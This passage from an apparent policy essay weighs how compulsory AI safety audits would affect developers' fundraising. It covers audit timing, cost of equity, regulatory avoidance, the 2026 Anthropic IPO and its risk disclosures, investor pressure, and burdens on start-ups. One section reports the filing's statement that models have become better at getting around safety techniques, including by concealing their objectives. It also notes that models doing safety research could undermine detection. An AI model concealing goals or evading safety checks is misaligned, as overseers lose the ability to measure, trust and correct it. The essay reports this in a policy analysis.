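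An audit also need not delay fundraising by three months. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a draft registration statement to the SEC, and it priced its shares 170 days later, on 18 November. If an AAL-2 audit took five months or less, an auditor who started in June could have finished it while the SEC was reviewing the draft.

Market changes during a delay could cost a company far more than the lost return. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, The Paypers (2026) reports. They lowered their estimates after a company briefing on its finances. When a group of large technology stocks fell 6.4 percent on 5 November, the valuations under discussion moved to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The shares then sold at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar rights. A 10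 percent fall in the share price would have cost Anthropic about $8 billion on the shares it sold. Prices could also rise, but a company that needs money can't always wait for that.

A regulator could reduce this risk by scheduling audits independently of share sales. If a developer completed an audit every year and reported major changes between audits, it could sell shares whenever the market was favorable.

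### The return investors demand

Investors accept a lower return from a company they consider less risky, so a good audit could make raising money cheaper. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in financial audits. It compared the cost of equity, which is the yearly return shareholders expect for holding a company's shares, at companies with and without weaknesses in their financial controls. The researchers estimated this return from share prices and analysts' forecasts.

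Companies with weak controls had a higher cost of equity, even after adjusting for other known risks. When an auditor's opinion revealed that a company's controls had improved or worsened, its cost of equity changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

A change of that size can be worth much more than the audit fee. A common way to value a company is to divide next year's expected cash payment to shareholders by the difference between the return they demand and the rate at which payments will grow. Suppose a hypothetical company will pay out $500 million next year, with payments growing by 5 percent a year. If investors demand 10 percent, the company is worth:

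$500 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $10 billion

If investors demand an 11 percent return, the company is worth only about $8.3 billion. Even a $50 million audit would be cheap for a company that could avoid this loss by fixing its controls and showing an auditor the repairs.

The evidence is disputed, however. Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007), in *Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity*, found that the difference in cost of equity between companies with weak and sound controls disappeared once they allowed for the companies' other characteristics and for errors in analysts' forecasts. Companies with weak controls tend to be smaller and less profitable, so investors may be reacting to their size and profits instead. The comparisons over time are more persuasive, although a company that repairs its controls may also be improving in other ways.

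The link between audits and funding may also be weaker for AI safety, because shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model. Shareholders would probably worry if an audit found that model weights were poorly protected, because a thief could sell the company's main product. They might react less to a small chance of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone.

### Avoiding the rule

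Companies sometimes stay small to avoid regulation. Many American disclosure and governance rules apply only when the value of a company's publicly held shares exceeds a threshold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) finds more companies just below these thresholds than a smooth distribution of sizes would produce. A company that gives up some growth to stay below a threshold presumably thinks the rule would cost it more than the growth is worth, so the paper uses the excess of companies there to estimate what the rules cost.

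One study estimated the total cost of several disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of the median listed company's market value. Audits are only one of the many requirements covered, and the estimate includes indirect burdens such as managers' time and the loss of secrets. But the study also concluded that regulation explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

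The number of companies listed on US stock exchanges fell from about 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,100 in 2012. Much of the fall came before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, though critics of the act blame it for the decline. Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013), in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, counted an average of 310 initial public offerings a year from 1980 to 2000 and only 99 a year from 2001 to 2012. They think the main reason is that small companies increasingly do better by selling themselves to a larger company that can bring their products to market quickly.

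Other studies find that regulation did have some effect. The number of companies that stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares continued to trade rose sharply, and *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) attributes most of the rise to Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress relaxed several disclosure rules for new companies in 2012, and *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) estimates that this led to 21 more initial public offerings a year, an increase of 25 percent. The increase was largest among companies with valuable secrets, such as drug developers. AI developers also have valuable secrets, so they may care more about who sees an audit report than about what the audit costs.

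Sarbanes-Oxley seems to have driven some small companies away from public markets, but it was probably not the main cause of the decline. An AI audit rule would probably have little effect on whether a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars goes public, but more effect on a developer that can barely afford to.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share sale is the first large test of how public investors respond to warnings about AI safety. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing earlier in the year, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

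The filing warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and describes several problems that would interest an auditor. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Models also write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could damage the work meant to detect such behavior. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and protect them properly.

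Anthropic also told investors that it might not be able to get insurance. According to Nolan, the filing says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* also reports that, because the AI insurance market is so new, the company might not get cover for some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Without cover, shareholders would bear more of the loss, which gives them a reason to want an independent check.

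Mowshowitz reads the filing as a commitment to keep embedded outside evaluators but not to slow down alone. Anthropic says that any wider slowing of development must involve the whole industry. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic concedes in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful competitors. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so an audit that delayed a new model could cost Anthropic more than one that delayed a share sale.

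Investors might want to know how much Anthropic spends on safety research, but the draft prospectus did not disclose it, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. A single week chosen by the company is weak evidence, and an auditor with a year of computing records could give investors a much better figure.

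Long warnings can also be hard to interpret. Jay Ritter, the University of Florida professor who co-wrote the study of missing share sales, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose many risks before going public. They do so partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors can't easily tell a serious warning from a routine one. An auditor could help by reporting, for example, how many models the company used internally before it finished testing them.

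At the ceremony that opened trading, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. This promise sounds stronger than the prospectus as Mowshowitz reads it. Buyers had no independent report on how the company would act if a safety delay became expensive.

### Investors who asked for delay

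On 15 October, New York City's Comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its US listing. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, he wrote that the company should work on its "unprecedented risks" instead of "proceeding headlong". Levine oversees pension funds that hold about $330 billion for more than 750,000 people.

He had little bargaining power, because the funds held only about $7 million of Anthropic through private investments and would soon own more regardless of what he wanted. They track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, so they would automatically buy Anthropic when it joined the index, a spokesperson said in AFP's report in the Daily Sabah.

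Six state financial officers made a milder request, asking in a letter for analyses of delays of 6, 12 and 24 months. The analyses would have given investors figures to debate. The simple calculation above puts the cost of a 24-month delay at about $16 billion, but nobody could predict the share price that far ahead.

In June, 13 state financial officers had similarly urged SpaceX to give shareholders more rights and its board more independence, according to the Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026). SpaceX went public that month. Public pension funds can criticize a share sale, but they can't stop it if enough other investors want the shares.

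Index funds weaken investors' influence further. A research firm cited by HeadTopics estimated that index funds would buy about 28 percent of the shares Anthropic was offering. Their managers can't reject a company for lacking an audit unless the firm that compiles the index excludes it.

Ordinary shareholders also can't easily demand an audit later. According to a critical Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic's share structure gives public shareholders no voice in how the company is run. Investors therefore have most of their influence before they buy, when they are also competing with one another for shares.

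### The sale and the demand for audits

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was several times the number on offer, and it raised both the number and the price. Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83, including more than 23 million from the founders, according to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion raised. It also arranged to sell about $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bringing the total for both sales to more than $107 billion.

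Investors did not insist on a completed safety audit before buying, but they may still have valued one. No otherwise identical developer with an audit sold shares that week, so nobody can tell whether an audit would have raised the price. METR's staff had been working inside Anthropic since October, which may have reassured some buyers even though it was not a pass-or-fail audit.

The buyers had different reasons. Index funds follow a formula, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia do business with Anthropic. A fund manager who thought an audit was worthwhile might still have bought, expecting other investors to take the shares if she refused. It is also hard to tell how much safety concerns contributed to the fall in valuations before the sale, because growth was slowing and technology shares in general were falling.

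Marta Khomyn argues in a commentary that disclosure works only when investors can put a price on a risk and choose to avoid it. She thinks they can do neither with catastrophic AI risk, because a disaster would affect the whole world and AI companies now make up a large part of ordinary pension funds. She wants governments to require independent testing before companies release powerful models. Her argument is strong for global disasters but weaker for risks such as the theft of a model's weights, which would directly hurt the company's shareholders and which investors could avoid by not holding its shares.

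Lawsuits may increase investors' demand for audits. In October, prosecutors from eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing risks and using inadequate safeguards, according to AFP. Investors who expect such cases to become expensive have a financial reason to want an AI company audited.

### Developers that can wait

Refusing money to a company has little effect if it already has enough. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the listing. Adding its proceeds from the public sale and the $26 billion from private sales gives about $236 billion, before fees and any spending since. Its computing purchases and leases for the next 12 months exceed $70 billion, according to BusinessToday. At that rate, the money would last more than three years even if the company earned nothing.

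Anthropic has revenue, but its obligations are also growing. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so it will probably want investors' money again. But if Congress made audits a condition of funding in 2027, Anthropic might be able to ignore the requirement for several years. An audit tied to yearly reporting would apply to the company sooner.

A developer with a profitable parent has even more freedom. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and can pay for AI research from its advertising business. Yet it also uses the capital markets, and in June it announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The plans included $30 billion in public offerings and a $40 billion program for selling shares gradually, the Miami Herald reports. A funding condition would therefore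 inconvenience Alphabet but could not shut its AI laboratory. The company could respond by borrowing less, building more slowly or spending more of its profits. xAI has a similar advantage because it merged in February with SpaceX, which then raised $75 billion.

A developer can postpone going public and still raise money privately, as OpenAI's case shows. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a $122 billion private funding round had valued the company at $852 billion by March. OpenAI had planned to list in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing after the Hugging Face attack. The company said it wanted to address safety first, while Yeni Şafak reports that it also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. According to The Paypers, OpenAI was already seeking commitments for another private round in October, reportedly at a value of $1.25 trillion before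 the new money. An audit condition that applied only to public share sales would not have covered any of this money either.

Anthropic also raised $65 billion privately in May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Singaporean and Qatari funds joined its $13 billion round in 2025, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reports. American securities law generally doesn't require a company to register shares that it sells entirely outside the United States. An audit condition attached to registration wouldn't cover those sales. To cover them, Congress would have to apply the condition to the developer regardless of where its investors live.

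A developer would find it much harder to move abroad than to find foreign investors, since it would have to relocate its researchers and secure chips and electricity elsewhere. Small companies may be the most willing to choose a different market. In *Regulation and Bonding* (2008), Piotroski and Srinivasan found that Sarbanes-Oxley did not noticeably change where large foreign companies chose to list, but small ones became less likely to choose an American exchange over London's market for smaller firms.

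### Smaller developers

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects large companies from new competitors. The audit fee lends some support to this argument, since a $50 million audit would use up a tenth of a $500 million funding round. Delay could hurt a start-up even more. A start-up with $240 million left that spends $40 million a month would run out of money during a seven-month audit.

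An audit requirement would also be unfair to newer companies. Anthropic has already raised more than $100 billion in a single month without a compulsory audit, while a competitor founded after the rule took effect might need one before raising its first billion. The largest developers also have the staff to influence the rules, and could support an expensive standard that they can easily afford.

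An audit would be a small obstacle compared with the cost of chips. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers. Any newcomer that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a $1 million audit. An audit might even help an unknown developer raise money, because investors have less reason to trust its claims than a famous developer's.

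Exempting small companies, the obvious remedy, causes problems too. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies kept their exemption from section 404 by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. An AI developer could keep each year's fundraising just under the exemption limit, or divide it among related companies. An exemption would also leave small developers with dangerous models unaudited.

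A cheaper audit would give developers less reason to stay under a fundraising threshold. Suppose an audit becomes compulsory at $1 billion of fundraising a year. A developer that wants to raise $1.1 billion would have to give up $100 million of funding to stay exempt. Few would do this to avoid a $1 million audit, but some might to avoid a $50 million one. The regulator could also increase the depth of the audit in several steps, so that no single step was expensive. It could count the fundraising of related companies together as well.

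Large developers could pay for start-ups' first audits. If 20 start-ups each needed a $1 million audit, a levy of $4 million on each of five large developers would cover the cost. The regulator could also let a start-up draw a fifth of its new funding before the audit finished, enough to pay salaries for a couple of months but not to train a frontier model.
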